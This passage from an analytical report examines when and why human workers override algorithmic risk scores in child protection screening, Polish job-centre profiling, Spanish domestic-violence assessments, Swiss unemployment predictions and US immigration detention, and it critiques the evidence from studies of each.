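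Caseworkers in Douglas County engaged most with the score when it surprised them, and they usually looked for a reason it was wrong instead of reconsidering the decision. Some of their complaints concerned the family's history. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the earlier concerns, including parental substance use, were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. Caseworkers also thought the tool would miss recent changes, such as a divorce or a parent stopping medication. In another case, a mother had injured her child during an altercation. A caseworker said the team would investigate whatever the score was, and guessed that the score would have been 1 if the family had no history.

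Other complaints were about single risk factors, especially alcohol. Teams seldom treated a parent's drinking as a reason to investigate unless it put the child in danger, for example because the parent drove drunk with the child in the car. When a report mentioned drinking but said that the parents had been sober for two weeks, caseworkers attributed the high score to the alcohol. They wanted the tool to respond more strongly to the earlier death of a child in the family.

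Caseworkers also pointed to facts about the family that the tool did not have. They justified closing four reports by saying that the family already had a social worker or that the parents had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor. In another case, they thought the score reflected old allegations against a biological parent, although the child was staying overnight with a new step-parent. They trusted reports from doctors and police officers more than those from divorcing parents.

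Some of these reasons, such as the child living with someone else, resemble Meehl's broken leg. Others are weaker, since a long history of reports may predict future harm even if the agency has investigated every one, and the tool's weights already reflect how such families fared in the past. Caseworkers also knew little about how the tool worked, and some wrongly assumed that it used criminal records. Their explanations are better evidence of what worried them about the family than of what was wrong with the score.

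### Two changed decisions

The researchers found only two reports in which a score changed the decision. In the first, a team had decided to close an allegation of physical abuse because it lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, one caseworker brought up the child's cuts again, since they could have come from scratching but nobody could rule out abuse. In the second, the team had decided to close an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had another open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker contacted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed investigating the two together. Both teams became more cautious after seeing a high score, and no team dropped an investigation because of a low one.

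Eiermann and colleagues also ran a logistic regression of the decision to investigate on the score and found no clear link (coefficient −0.02, standard error 0.04, p = 0.72). They take this as confirmation that the scores seldom led caseworkers to reconsider.

The regression only weakly supports that conclusion. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.06 per point, so for two reports ten points apart, the odds of investigating the higher-scoring one could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.8 times the odds for the other. A fairly strong link in either direction would fit the data.

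The regression also can't establish whether scores influenced decisions. In Allegheny, screeners investigated high-scoring referrals more often even before they could see any scores, because their decisions and the scores were partly based on the same history. A link between scores and decisions therefore doesn't prove influence. The lack of a link doesn't rule it out either, since a few changed decisions would barely affect the coefficient. The transcripts are better evidence because they show what teams decided before and after they opened the score.

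Even so, the transcripts describe one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. The order of the discussion probably mattered too, because a team that has spent ten minutes reaching a decision may find it harder to change its mind than a screener who sees the score at the start. The same tool might change more decisions in a county that displays the score first.

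### The Douglas County trial

The recordings were part of a year-long randomised trial that began in February 2019, according to *Douglas County Decision Aid*, a page by the tool's developers at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand. The county randomly assigned screening teams to work with or without the score. This allows a direct comparison between the two groups, which the transcripts alone do not.

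Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, who also co-wrote the transcript study, reported the results in *Algorithms and Decision-Making* (2025). Teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to close low-risk ones. The transcripts help explain why the effect was small, since teams dismissed most scores that surprised them. But the transcripts come from the same trial, so they don't independently confirm the effect. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, an earlier version of the trial paper also reported that the score cut the time spent on each report by about 5 percent.

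A trial in Northampton County, reported in Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo's *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, found a similar pattern at a later stage of the process. The trial randomly varied whether supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual records for 4,752 child referrals. The score led to more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, but changed little for children at lower risk. Grimon and Mills's field experiment *Better Together?* (2025) measured child injuries to examine whether such changes protect children.

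### A score that only morning teams could see

In the western county, low-risk cases seem to have changed more, although the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide. Haim and Vaithianathan analysed both the effect of having the morning-only score available, whether or not the team looked at it, and the effect of the team using it.

The table shows the estimated percentage-point change in the share of referrals that teams sent for investigation. The figures combine the published coefficients from the models with the most adjustments, which account for the supervisor, the date and features of the case.

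| Tool's risk level | Score available | Score used |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 | −1.8 |
| Low | −4.0 | −9.1 |
| Medium | −2.2 | −8.6 |
| High | +4.8 | −4.2 |
| Very high | +1.6 | −1.7 |

Both columns show fewer investigations of low-risk referrals, which is the paper's main finding. In the first column, teams investigated more high-risk referrals when the score was available, as in the Douglas County trial, but in the second they investigated fewer when they used it. According to the paper's summary, the tool did not increase investigations of higher-risk referrals, which fits the second column better than the first.

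The first column deserves more weight, because teams chose whether to open the score and may have done so mainly for difficult cases. Its estimates still depend on morning and afternoon teams being otherwise comparable, which the researchers could not properly check. Many of the estimates are also imprecise. For example, the 3.7-point drop for very low-risk referrals has a standard error of 2.3 and could be due to chance.

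Adjustments greatly change the estimated effects of using the score. Without them, the estimated drop in investigations of low-risk referrals is 14 points instead of 9. The county can choose between a formal investigation and a less intrusive family assessment, and Haim and Vaithianathan report that the tool moved lower-risk families away from the formal kind. This finding is much less certain than the drop in investigations overall, because the drop in formal investigations of low-risk referrals is 16 points without adjustments but only about 1 point with all of them.

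Haim and Vaithianathan report that the effects were concentrated in the first months and then faded, but they don't estimate how quickly. Teams were still opening the score, since use of the tool seems to have increased over time. The researchers suggest that staff may have learned to anticipate the scores or begun to disregard them, or that the tool may have become less accurate.

If staff learned from the scores, the gap between morning and afternoon sessions could have shrunk even though the tool was still influencing decisions. Caseworkers and supervisors chose sessions to suit their schedules, so the same person could work in a morning team one week and an afternoon team the next, and apply in the afternoon what they had learned from the scores in the morning. Haim and Vaithianathan think it unlikely that staff learned enough from occasional sessions to distort the results. An agency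 could test this by comparing afternoon decisions by staff who had often seen scores with those by staff who had rarely seen them.

### Case features that recur

Several case features appear in more than one of these studies, but the evidence for them differs. Logs record workers' decisions in many cases but seldom their reasons. Workers have also explained their decisions, but most of the detailed explanations come from the Douglas County meetings.

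| Case feature | Usual departure from the score | Evidence from logs | Workers' explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| History missing from the score | Upward | Allegheny, thousands of referrals | Douglas County |
| Serious new allegation, little history | Upward | Indirect, from Allegheny screeners' own ratings | Douglas County |
| High score based on old, closed reports | Downward | None in these studies | Douglas County |
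| High score that workers blame on one factor, such as alcohol | Downward | None in these studies | Douglas County |
| Family already receiving help | Downward | None in these studies | Douglas County |
| Closing the report needs approval | Fewer downward overrides | Allegheny, 41 wrong flags | Some Allegheny screeners felt pressure to follow the tool |

The best-supported pattern is that workers go above a low score when they know something the tool has missed. The evidence on why they go below a high score comes almost entirely from caseworkers' own accounts, often given after the decision. The table omits race because De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear difference between racial groups in how closely screeners followed the tool.

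The effect of a score's position on the scale is less clear. Douglas County caseworkers said they learned nothing from middling scores, yet in the western county, teams that used the score investigated fewer medium-risk referrals. The western county teams may have paid more attention to these scores than the Douglas County teams did. Or they may have had limited time for investigations and spent it on other families, as probably happened in Allegheny, where flagged referrals took up a larger share.

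An analyst could test most of the caseworkers' explanations with data that agencies already hold. The western county's system codes up to 34 reasons for a referral and 51 types of reporter, and it identifies families with an open case, who account for 14 percent of the children in the data. The analyst could also use the dates of earlier reports to test the complaint about old history. If caseworkers discount old history, then among reports with a score of 19, they should close more of those where the family's last referral was eight years ago than of those where it was last spring.

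## How workload, approval rules and experience affect overrides

Differences between cases explain only some of the variation in overrides. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring tool to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. Early statistics cited in *Poland*, an article by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, indicated that staff changed the tool's result in just under 1 percent of cases. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) puts the share below 4 percent. Both figures are well below the 9 percent or more in US federal probation and in Ontario.

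### How the Polish tool worked

The tool was a questionnaire with 24 questions. The software filled in eight from the person's file, including age, gender and education. A caseworker answered the other 16 during an interview by choosing from fixed lists. The question about the main obstacle to finding work, for example, had 22 possible answers.

Each answer or combination of answers earned 0 to 8 points, with more points for people the labour ministry considered harder to employ. The software added the points into two totals, one for how far the person was from finding work and one for how ready they were to take a job. It then multiplied the totals by coefficients and compared the result with fixed cut-offs.

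| Profile | Help available | Share of unemployed people |
|---|---|---|
| I (closest to work) | Job placement, and some other services if justified | 2 to 5% |
| II | The widest range, including training and subsidised jobs, with penalties for not cooperating | About two-thirds |
| III (furthest from work) | Optional or outsourced programmes, which hardly existed | About 30% |

Under the law, help was supposed to suit each person's needs, but the ministry did not base the cut-offs on a study of needs. Internal documents show that it adjusted the formula on pilot data until about 60 percent of people fell into profile II and 20 percent into each of the others. In 2015 it changed the targets to 70 and 15 percent. The ministry estimated that the new formula would affect the profiles of more than a tenth of all unemployed people, far more than caseworkers ever changed through overrides.

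Caseworkers could accept the proposed profile without explanation but had to justify refusing it. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned an override. An override also often did little for the unemployed person, because moving from profile III to profile II opened up more programmes only if the job centre had money for them. In 2011, before profiling began, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people had received a place on any such programme.

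Caseworkers could also change a profile without overriding it, by choosing which answer to enter. The questionnaire asked for the main reason a person had registered and allowed only one answer. Its designers treated registering for health insurance as a sign of lower employability, and registering to get help finding a job as the right motivation. If a person gave both reasons, the caseworker had to pick one, and that choice could affect the profile. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why staff who were critical of the tool seldom overrode it. It found that some staff worked around the tool without openly correcting it. The log would record this kind of input adjustment as acceptance.

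### Four groups of factors

*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a mixed-methods study of Polish job centres, identifies four types of factors that affected caseworkers' checking of an algorithmic tool, relating to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Much of the earlier research instead attributed excessive reliance on algorithms to the limits of human thinking, such as automation bias.

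*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, another paper on the Polish tool, describes how policy-makers promoted it.

| Type of factor | Example from the Polish job centres | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Policy-makers called the tool's results "objective" and staff's own assessments "subjective" | *Changing social citizenship through information technology* |
| Organisation | Staff lacked time and feared repercussions from supervisors | AlgorithmWatch |
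| Professionalism | Caseworkers differed in how they dealt with responsibility for the decision | Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska |
| Technology | The scoring formula was hidden | Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur |

The types overlap. The ministry hid the formula partly to stop unemployed people from manipulating their results, so this example could also go under policy. An analyst can use the four headings as a checklist for interviews but shouldn't expect to estimate a separate effect for each.

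How offices were organised probably mattered a good deal in Poland, because offices with the same software and law used the tool in very different ways. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer's result was in effect the decision, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment. Sometimes staff adjusted the decision to meet the unemployed person's expectations. A national override rate averages over these practices, so analysts should calculate a separate rate for each office.

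### Time per case

Accepting a risk level takes a click, while overriding it can mean rereading the file, writing a justification and finding a supervisor to approve it. If an adviser has 20 minutes per person and an override takes another 10, each override takes half the time available for someone else's interview. She will probably save overrides for the cases where she is most certain or where the most is at stake.

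A heavy workload can also encourage overrides. A hotline screener who closes a high-scoring report because no investigator is free makes a downward override that saves work. The federal probation researchers suspected that workload also prompted some upward overrides, for people whose electronic tags or unpaid penalties took up officers' time. An analyst should therefore examine how workload relates to upward and downward overrides separately.

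The Polish evidence on time pressure consists of reports about why staff behaved as they did. These are plausible, but they don't show how many more overrides staff would have made with lighter caseloads. An analyst can get a better idea from a decision log that records when each case arrived, by comparing the same worker's override rate on busy and quiet days and adjusting for the score and type of case. This works best where cases arrive in an unpredictable order and workers don't put off difficult ones until quieter days.

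*Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper on child protection in the United States, argues more broadly that busy staff come to follow the algorithm's recommendations by default, and that their work shifts from analysing cases to verifying results and handling exceptions. The paper uses national records of child protection cases from 2010 to 2023. Its stacked difference-in-differences design compares the change in counties that adopted a predictive screening tool with the change over the same period in counties without one, then pools the comparisons for different adoption dates.

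After adoption, the number of investigations did not increase. The substantiation rate, which is the share of investigations that confirm abuse or neglect, fell by about 15 percent. Investigations also took an average of 7.36 days longer, or about 14 percent. The substantiation rate fell only for referrals from professionals such as teachers and doctors, whose referrals are normally the most likely to be confirmed. The decline was similar for white and non-white children. The paper concludes that the tools led staff to misclassify some of the most valuable referrals.

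The paper infers deference from these outcomes without observing any overrides, and other explanations fit the same figures. Many of the tools predict whether a child will be removed from home within two years, not whether the latest allegation is true. A screener who uses such a score thoughtfully may investigate more families with long-term problems and fewer with a single provable incident, which would lower the substantiation rate even without blind deference. Counties may also have changed their standards of proof or other procedures when they introduced their tools.

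Detailed evidence from two counties also gives some reason to doubt that workers defer automatically. In Douglas County, caseworkers explained away most of the scores that surprised them, and in Allegheny, screeners investigated many families whose displayed scores were too low. Those counties may be unusual, since both allowed researchers to examine their decisions closely. Decision logs from several of the adopting counties would help show whether deference caused the decline in substantiation. If it did, substantiation should have fallen most where screeners accepted the most recommendations, especially where their caseloads were heaviest.

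### When only one choice needs approval

Many agencies ask for a reason or a supervisor's approval only when a worker departs from the tool. Some require approval only for changes in one direction. Suppose a worker reviews 100 risk levels and thinks 10 are too low and 10 are too high. She can raise a level freely but needs approval to lower one, and she decides only half of the downward changes are worth the trouble. The log will contain 10 upward and 5 downward overrides. An analyst who did not know the rule would conclude that she was more worried about missing dangerous cases than about overreacting, although her judgments were evenly balanced.

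Approval rules may discourage overrides without preventing them. Allegheny required a supervisor's approval to close a referral with a mandatory flag, yet staff did not investigate 37 percent of the 1,494 flagged referrals in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*. That figure doesn't show how many more they would have closed without the rule. Comparing overrides before and after a rule change can help show the rule's effect, as it did in US immigration detention.

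Spain's police work under a stricter one-way rule when they use VioGén, a system that assesses the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software calculates a risk level, which determines what protection the police provide. In a 2022 external audit, the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the calculated level in about 95 percent of cases. They could raise it if they thought the woman was in greater danger, but they could not lower it.

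The 95 percent therefore includes every case in which an officer thought the level was too high. If officers thought 5 levels in 100 were too low and 15 too high, they would agree with the tool in only 80 cases, but the log would still contain 95 acceptances. The 95 percent also includes women already at the highest level, whose level officers could not change, so an upward override rate should leave them out.

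The rule makes sense because a wrongly lowered level could leave a woman without protection. But, as with the South Australian form, the log can't show where staff think the tool overestimates the danger. The police could let officers record that they think a level is too high without changing the protection.

### Fear of blame

Accepting a recommendation can protect a worker from blame, because she can point to the tool's advice if the case goes badly. After an override, she has to defend her own judgment. Albright explains the effect of recommendations on Kentucky's bail judges in this way, arguing that a recommendation to release someone protected judges from blame if the person committed a new offence.

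A field experiment in Switzerland suggests that fear of blame can also have a different effect when a tool makes a prediction without recommending an action. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) studied job centres in the canton of Fribourg, where an algorithm predicted how many days each newly registered person would remain unemployed. The aim was to identify people at risk of long unemployment and give them more help early. Caseworkers made all the decisions about meetings, training programmes and penalties, with no recommendation to override.

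The experiment covered 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers between October 2013 and February 2014. After the first meeting with a job seeker, the caseworker recorded information about them and estimated how long they would be unemployed. The system then showed the algorithm's prediction for a random half of each caseworker's job seekers. Because every caseworker had cases with and without predictions, differences between strict and lenient caseworkers can't explain the results.

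The predictions changed caseworkers' expectations only modestly. About three months later, caseworkers gave a new estimate for 1,174 of the job seekers. Estimates fell by an average of 8 days more when caseworkers had seen a prediction than in the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance (standard error 4.7). For people with predictions of 90 days or less, the difference was about 24 days, but that figure is also imprecise. By the time they gave the new estimates, caseworkers had learned a good deal about these people from other sources, which may have hidden an earlier effect of the predictions.

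Caseworkers' behaviour changed more clearly, but in the opposite direction to the one intended. Showing caseworkers the prediction raised the share of people with predictions of 90 days or less who had a second meeting within 30 days by about 6 percentage points. It did not increase meetings for people with long predictions, whom the tool was supposed to help. Programme assignments, penalties and the number of job applications caseworkers required changed little.

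The next table shows the change in second meetings, in percentage points, by the algorithm's prediction and the caseworker's first estimate. The figures combine the published coefficients.

| Caseworker's estimate | Prediction up to 90 days | Prediction 91–180 days | Prediction over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 days | +12.9 | +5.5 | −3.6 |
| 91–180 days | 0.0 | −7.0 | −0.5 |
| Over 180 days | +5.9 | −2.2 | +0.4 |

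The share of job seekers with an early second meeting rose most among people whom both the caseworker and the algorithm expected to find work quickly. It fell most among those whom both placed in the middle. Across all job seekers, the share barely changed (0.9 percentage points, standard error 1.1), so caseworkers seem to have moved meetings from some people to others. The estimates for individual groups are imprecise, and the smaller differences between groups may be due to chance.

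When caseworkers saw the prediction, the share of people with short predicted unemployment who found a job within three months was also about 7 percentage points higher. Arni and Körtner found no sign that these people ended up in worse jobs, as measured by later earnings and how many registered as unemployed again.

One explanation for helping the easiest cases is cream-skimming, in which staff focus on people likely to succeed because this improves their own results. Arni and Körtner doubt that this happened here, because caseworkers in the comparison group did not arrange more early meetings for people they themselves expected to find work quickly. The pattern appeared only when caseworkers saw the algorithm's predictions.

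Their own explanation is that supervisors can judge a caseworker against the prediction. If nobody has predicted how long someone will be unemployed, the caseworker can attribute a long spell to that person's difficult circumstances. If the algorithm predicted 60 days and the person is still unemployed after 120, the supervisor may ask what the caseworker did wrong. The caseworker can avoid this by giving more help to people who are predicted to find work quickly.

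The model makes this precise. Let **p** be the predicted duration, **b** the duration that the caseworker expects if she makes no extra effort, and **κ** (kappa) the allowance that supervisors make, so that the standard is κp days. Effort **e** runs from 0 to 1 and shortens the expected duration to b(1 − e). To meet the standard, the caseworker needs an effort of at least

e = 1 − κp / b

Suppose κ is 1 and the prediction is 60 days, so the caseworker has to meet a standard of 60 days. If she expects the spell to last 80 days, she has to shorten it by a quarter, which may be possible. If she expects 200 days, she has to shorten it by 70 percent, and may decide that she will miss the standard whatever she does. If the prediction is 180 days and she expects 80, she meets the standard without extra effort. The model therefore predicts the most extra effort when the prediction is short and the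 caseworker is optimistic, as in the top left cell of the table.

The experiment is strong evidence that showing predictions changed how caseworkers used their time, but much weaker evidence that fear of blame was the reason. Arni and Körtner did not measure that fear or vary whether supervisors could see the predictions. Caseworkers might instead have taken a prediction of short unemployment as a sign that one more meeting would get the person into a job. To separate the two explanations, an agency could show all the predictions to caseworkers but a random half of the predictions to supervisors.

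The algorithm was also very inaccurate, explaining less than 1 percent of the variation in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3 percent for the caseworkers' own estimates. Better predictions might have changed expectations more. But if Arni and Körtner are right about blame, they could also strengthen the incentive to help the wrong people, because supervisors would have more reason to treat the predictions as a standard.

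### Training and knowledge of the tool

A worker who doesn't know what goes into a score can't tell whether she has information that the tool lacks. For example, the Douglas County caseworkers who wrongly assumed that their tool used criminal records might leave a low score alone because they thought it already reflected a father's conviction. That conviction could be a good reason for an upward override.

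Allegheny gave its screeners and managers a three-hour training session before it introduced its tool. They learned what predictive risk modelling is, how developers had built the model and how well it predicted. Nobody yet knew about the fault that later distorted the scores, so the session could not have taught screeners to recognise the errors. All the full-time and occasional screeners attended, so the same office has no untrained group to compare them with.

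Training in Fribourg apparently increased caseworkers' use of the system. They found the questionnaire slow and repetitive, and early on they largely refused to complete it. After a training session in September 2013, participation settled at about 90 percent. Supervisors had also issued instructions that made the questionnaire almost compulsory, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the training. The increase does not show that caseworkers became better at recognising wrong predictions.

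Knowing how many points each answer brings can also reduce the number of recorded overrides, because caseworkers can more easily choose answers that produce the profile they want instead of overriding the result. In Poland, the ministry kept the scoring secret until the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, won access to it and published it. AlgorithmWatch reports that this helped unemployed people understand the system, but that some of them also used it to influence their results. An agency that explains its scoring to staff should therefore watch for changes in the answers as well as in the override rate.

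An agency can test its training by introducing it in stages. It could train a random half of its offices in March and the rest in September, and compare the two groups' overrides over the summer. Good training should lead to more overrides when the tool is wrong and fewer when it is right, so counting overrides would not be enough. Giving both groups the same set of old cases, some with deliberately wrong risk levels, would show whether trained staff are better at telling wrong levels from right ones.

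### Experience

Experienced workers may rely less on the tool's score because they have more past cases to compare a new one with, and some learned the job before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* tested this on 28,736 Allegheny referrals from December 2016 to December 2019, excluding those in which staff had no discretion.

The study divided 76 screeners into three groups. The 11 senior screeners had each handled at least 300 referrals before the tool's launch and at least 300 after it. The 16 junior screeners started after the launch and had each handled at least 300. The other 49, whom the study calls temporary, handled about a quarter of all referrals.

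Senior screeners sent more referrals to investigation at almost every score. To check whether different cases explained this, the study used a regression that adjusted for the month, the supervisor and the referral's characteristics. These included the number, age and gender of the children and alleged perpetrators, the types of allegation, and whether the law required the caller to report. The standard errors allow for correlation between decisions by the same screener.

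Among otherwise similar referrals, each extra point on the displayed score was associated with a rise in the chance of an investigation of 0.78 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.09 percentage points for junior screeners. By these estimates, junior screeners were about 10 percentage points less likely than senior ones to investigate a referral scoring 1, but only about 4 percentage points less likely to investigate one scoring 20.

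The difference in how closely senior and junior screeners followed the score is statistically significant but small, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.6 points per point of score. It is based on only 27 regular screeners, so a few unusual people could have influenced it. Supervisors also told the researchers that they sometimes gave more complex cases to experienced staff. The average displayed scores were almost the same (13.3 for senior and 13.0 for junior screeners), but a frightened caller or a confusing family situation might not show in the score.

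The temporary screeners complicate the explanation. Their decisions followed the score about as closely as those of senior screeners, though they might be expected to rely on it most. The researchers suggest that temporary screeners may have used the tool too rarely to get into the habit of relying on it. The group is also mixed, because it includes anyone who didn't meet the 300-referral thresholds, even a veteran who left soon after the launch.

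Experience also did not clearly help screeners deal with wrong scores. When the displayed score was too low and the referral had no mandatory flag, the chance of an investigation was 14 percentage points higher among senior screeners, 15 among junior screeners and 14 among temporary screeners than when the displayed score was correct. The differences between groups could easily be due to chance. Newer staff may have followed the score a little more closely in general while still noticing the same missing history as their colleagues.

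The study measures how closely decisions matched the score, not whether they were right. It also can't separate the effect of years of experience from that of having learned to screen without a tool, because every senior screener had both. If independent judgment comes from years on the job, junior staff will develop it in time. But if it comes from learning without a score, it will disappear as older staff retire, unless new screeners practise on cases with the score hidden. An agency could test this by hiding the score from a random half of its new recruits during their first months and comparing the two groups' decisions a year later.

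### What a low override rate can mean

A low override rate does not prove that a tool is accurate, as the Polish case shows. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) concluded that the profiling tool failed basic methodological standards. The data about unemployed people were unreliable, and the ministry had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to its prior assumptions. In an official evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 percent said that the system should change.

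The same override rate does not prove automation bias on its own. ITA's *Human in the Loop* (2025), which announces a seminar by Sztandar-Sztanderska in Vienna, says that Polish staff relied too much on the tool's advice, but her conclusion draws on a mixed-methods study rather than the rate alone. A caseworker who knows that a profile is wrong but accepts it because she has no time to justify a change has a different problem, which a warning about trusting computers won't solve.

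Three invented offices show how different practices can produce the same rate. Each handles 100 cases and records one override.

| What staff do | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the case and agree with the level | 99 | 79 | 20 |
| Disagree and change an answer to get another level | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Disagree but accept the level to avoid extra work | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Accept the level without checking the case | 0 | 0 | 79 |
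| Override the level | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Office B needs simpler override rules and perhaps more staff. Staff in Office C may have automation bias, but only if checking the 79 cases would have revealed errors. If the tool was right in all of them, staff missed no errors, though they couldn't have known that without checking. Even in Office A, the agreement doesn't prove the tool is accurate, because staff and the tool may rely on the same incomplete records and make the same mistakes.

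An analyst can distinguish the offices from their accepted cases. The eight changed answers in Office B should appear in the edit history. A record of which documents staff opened, and for how long, would suggest that most cases in Office C went unchecked. To detect cases like the 12 that staff accepted reluctantly, the agency could add a box where staff can record that they disagree with a level without justifying it or asking for approval. If many staff tick the box but few override, the procedure is probably discouraging overrides.

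## How immigration officers responded when the recommendation rules changed

Poland's labour ministry adjusted its profiling formula to reach target sizes for the three profiles. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, adjusted its Risk Classification Assessment partly because supervisors overrode it so often. The tool recommends whether to detain or release someone during a deportation case. ICE piloted it in Baltimore and Washington from July 2012 and had introduced it nationwide by the end of January 2013.

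### How the tool reached a recommendation

In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) reconstructed the scoring from more than 1,700 pages of government documents that they and their colleagues obtained through a lawsuit. An ICE officer first records any special vulnerability, such as a serious illness or pregnancy. The software checks whether the law requires detention, then adds up points for danger to the public, mostly from criminal records, and for flight risk, mostly from interview answers.

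A bond is a payment of at least $1,500 that lets a person leave immigration detention.

| Flight risk | Low danger (0 to 4) | Medium danger (5 to 11) | High danger (12 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (−5 or less) | Release | Supervisor decides | Detain, bond possible |
| Medium (−4 to 1) | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain, bond possible |
| High (2 or more) | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible |

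A hypothetical man lives with his family (−1), has been at the same address for a year (−1), has an American child (−2) and carries valid identification (−1), giving him a flight score of −5. If he has no criminal record, the tool recommends release. A single drink-driving charge, even without a conviction, adds 7 points for danger. It can also add a point for flight risk, because the training materials told officers to consider such charges when assessing substance abuse. He is now medium risk on both scales, and the tool leaves the decision to a supervisor.

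The officer marks whether she agrees with the recommendation and can add comments. A supervisor then makes the final decision and must explain any override. If the tool leaves the decision to the supervisor instead of making a recommendation, he can detain the person without explaining why.

In February 2013, supervisors were overriding 25 percent of recommendations. The tool recommended detention without bond for 47 percent of people, and supervisors ordered it for 76 percent. The most common cause was expedited removal, a fast-track deportation procedure. The tool recommended bond for people in this procedure, although the law generally required ICE to detain them. These were effectively policy overrides, and ICE changed the recommendation rule within months.

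Drink-driving was the next most common cause. Some field offices detained everyone with such a charge, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. ICE had told supervisors that the tool did not replace local bond policy, so an override that looked like one supervisor's judgment may have followed a policy of the whole office.

### Dissent from low and high risk levels

In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) analysed 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016. They studied dissent, a written objection to the tool's recommendation. An officer's dissent becomes an override only if the supervisor adopts it.

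Koulish and Calvo compared how often officers disagreed with the tool's low-danger and high-danger ratings. They take more frequent disagreement with the low ratings as a sign that officers lean towards detention. ICE used 19 versions of the tool during the period they studied, so they analysed two long-running versions separately to keep the scoring rules constant.

| | Version 2.3 (from 2012) | Version 6.3 (to 2016) |
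|---|---|---|
| Cases | 124,303 | 99,422 |
| Dissent, low danger | 32.6% | 20.3% |
| Dissent, high danger | 17.8% | 1.7% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 14.9 | 18.6 |
| Part explained by measured features | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| Unexplained part | 4.7 | 9.9 |

The last two rows come from an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which splits a gap between two groups into a part due to their different circumstances and a part that remains when circumstances are the same. Suppose there are only two offices, and officers in Office A object more often to everything.

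| | Share of low-danger cases | Dissent, low danger | Share of high-danger cases | Dissent, high danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 80% | 25% | 30% | 15% |
| Office B | 20% | 10% | 70% | 5% |

1. Average dissent is 22 percent for low-danger cases (0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 10) and 8 percent for high-danger cases (0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 5). The gap is 14 points.
2. Now keep the low-danger cases in their own offices but apply the dissent rates for high-danger cases. The average is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = 13 percent.
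3. The difference between 13 and 8 is the explained part. These 5 points arise because more of the low-danger cases are in Office A.
4. The difference between 22 and 13 is the unexplained part. These 9 points arise because officers in the same office treat the two kinds of case differently.

Koulish and Calvo's model does this for several features at once, including the office, its caseload, the person's flight risk and the number of days to the nearest presidential election. They call the unexplained part "punitive bias". That term is too strong, because the unexplained part also includes any good reason for dissent that the model leaves out. For example, the tool doesn't account for threats to national security, so an officer who objects to a low rating for that reason is acting on a relevant fact the tool omits, as in Meehl's broken-leg example.

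The gap also doesn't show whether officers who dissented wanted a harsher or more lenient decision. Under version 2.3, the tool usually recommended detention with the possibility of bond for high-danger cases, so an officer who objected may have wanted the harsher option of refusing bond. By version 6.3, it recommended detention without bond for these cases, so officers could object only by asking for something more lenient. That change alone could explain much of the fall in high-danger dissent from 17.8 to 1.7 percent, and therefore why the gap widened.

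### Caseloads, elections and a union endorsement

Koulish and Calvo expected busy officers to dissent less, which would shrink the unexplained gap. A larger office caseload was associated with a smaller unexplained gap under version 2.3, as they expected, but with a larger one under version 6.3.

The unexplained gap was larger closer to an election under both versions. Overall officer dissent rose from about 4 percent to almost 14 percent as the 2016 election approached, although the scoring rules had not changed. But caseloads were rising at the same time, and the correlation between an office's caseload and the number of days left before the election was −0.85, so a model can't reliably separate their effects. After the 2012 election, dissent fell from 30 percent to a little over 15 percent, but officers were also getting used to a new tool.

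A shorter episode gives better evidence of a political effect. On Monday 26 September 2016, the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump for president. Officers objected to an average of 26 percent of low-danger ratings in the 44 days around the announcement, but to 43.5 percent the next day and 53.1 percent the day after that. Caseloads and scoring rules are unlikely to have changed enough in that time to explain the increase.

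The size of the effect is uncertain. The decomposition attributes 4.6 points of the gap to the endorsement, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just above zero to about 9. It also gives an average dissent rate of 7.4 percent for low-danger ratings over the same 44 days, which is inconsistent with the 26 percent reported elsewhere in the paper.

### How dissent changed the rules

In January 2014, ICE headquarters told field offices that it was revising the scores to bring them closer to the decisions staff were already making. It expected supervisors to need fewer overrides. The revision raised the points for a recent drug possession conviction from 2 to 4 and lowered the upper limit of the low danger level from 4 points to 3.

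In 2013, the tool would have recommended releasing someone with one such conviction and a low flight risk, and a supervisor who detained him had to explain the override. From January 2014, the tool rated the same person a medium danger and left the decision to the supervisor, who could detain him without recording an override. Evans and Koulish found that ICE based the change on supervisors' past decisions, not on evidence that people rated low had committed new crimes after release.

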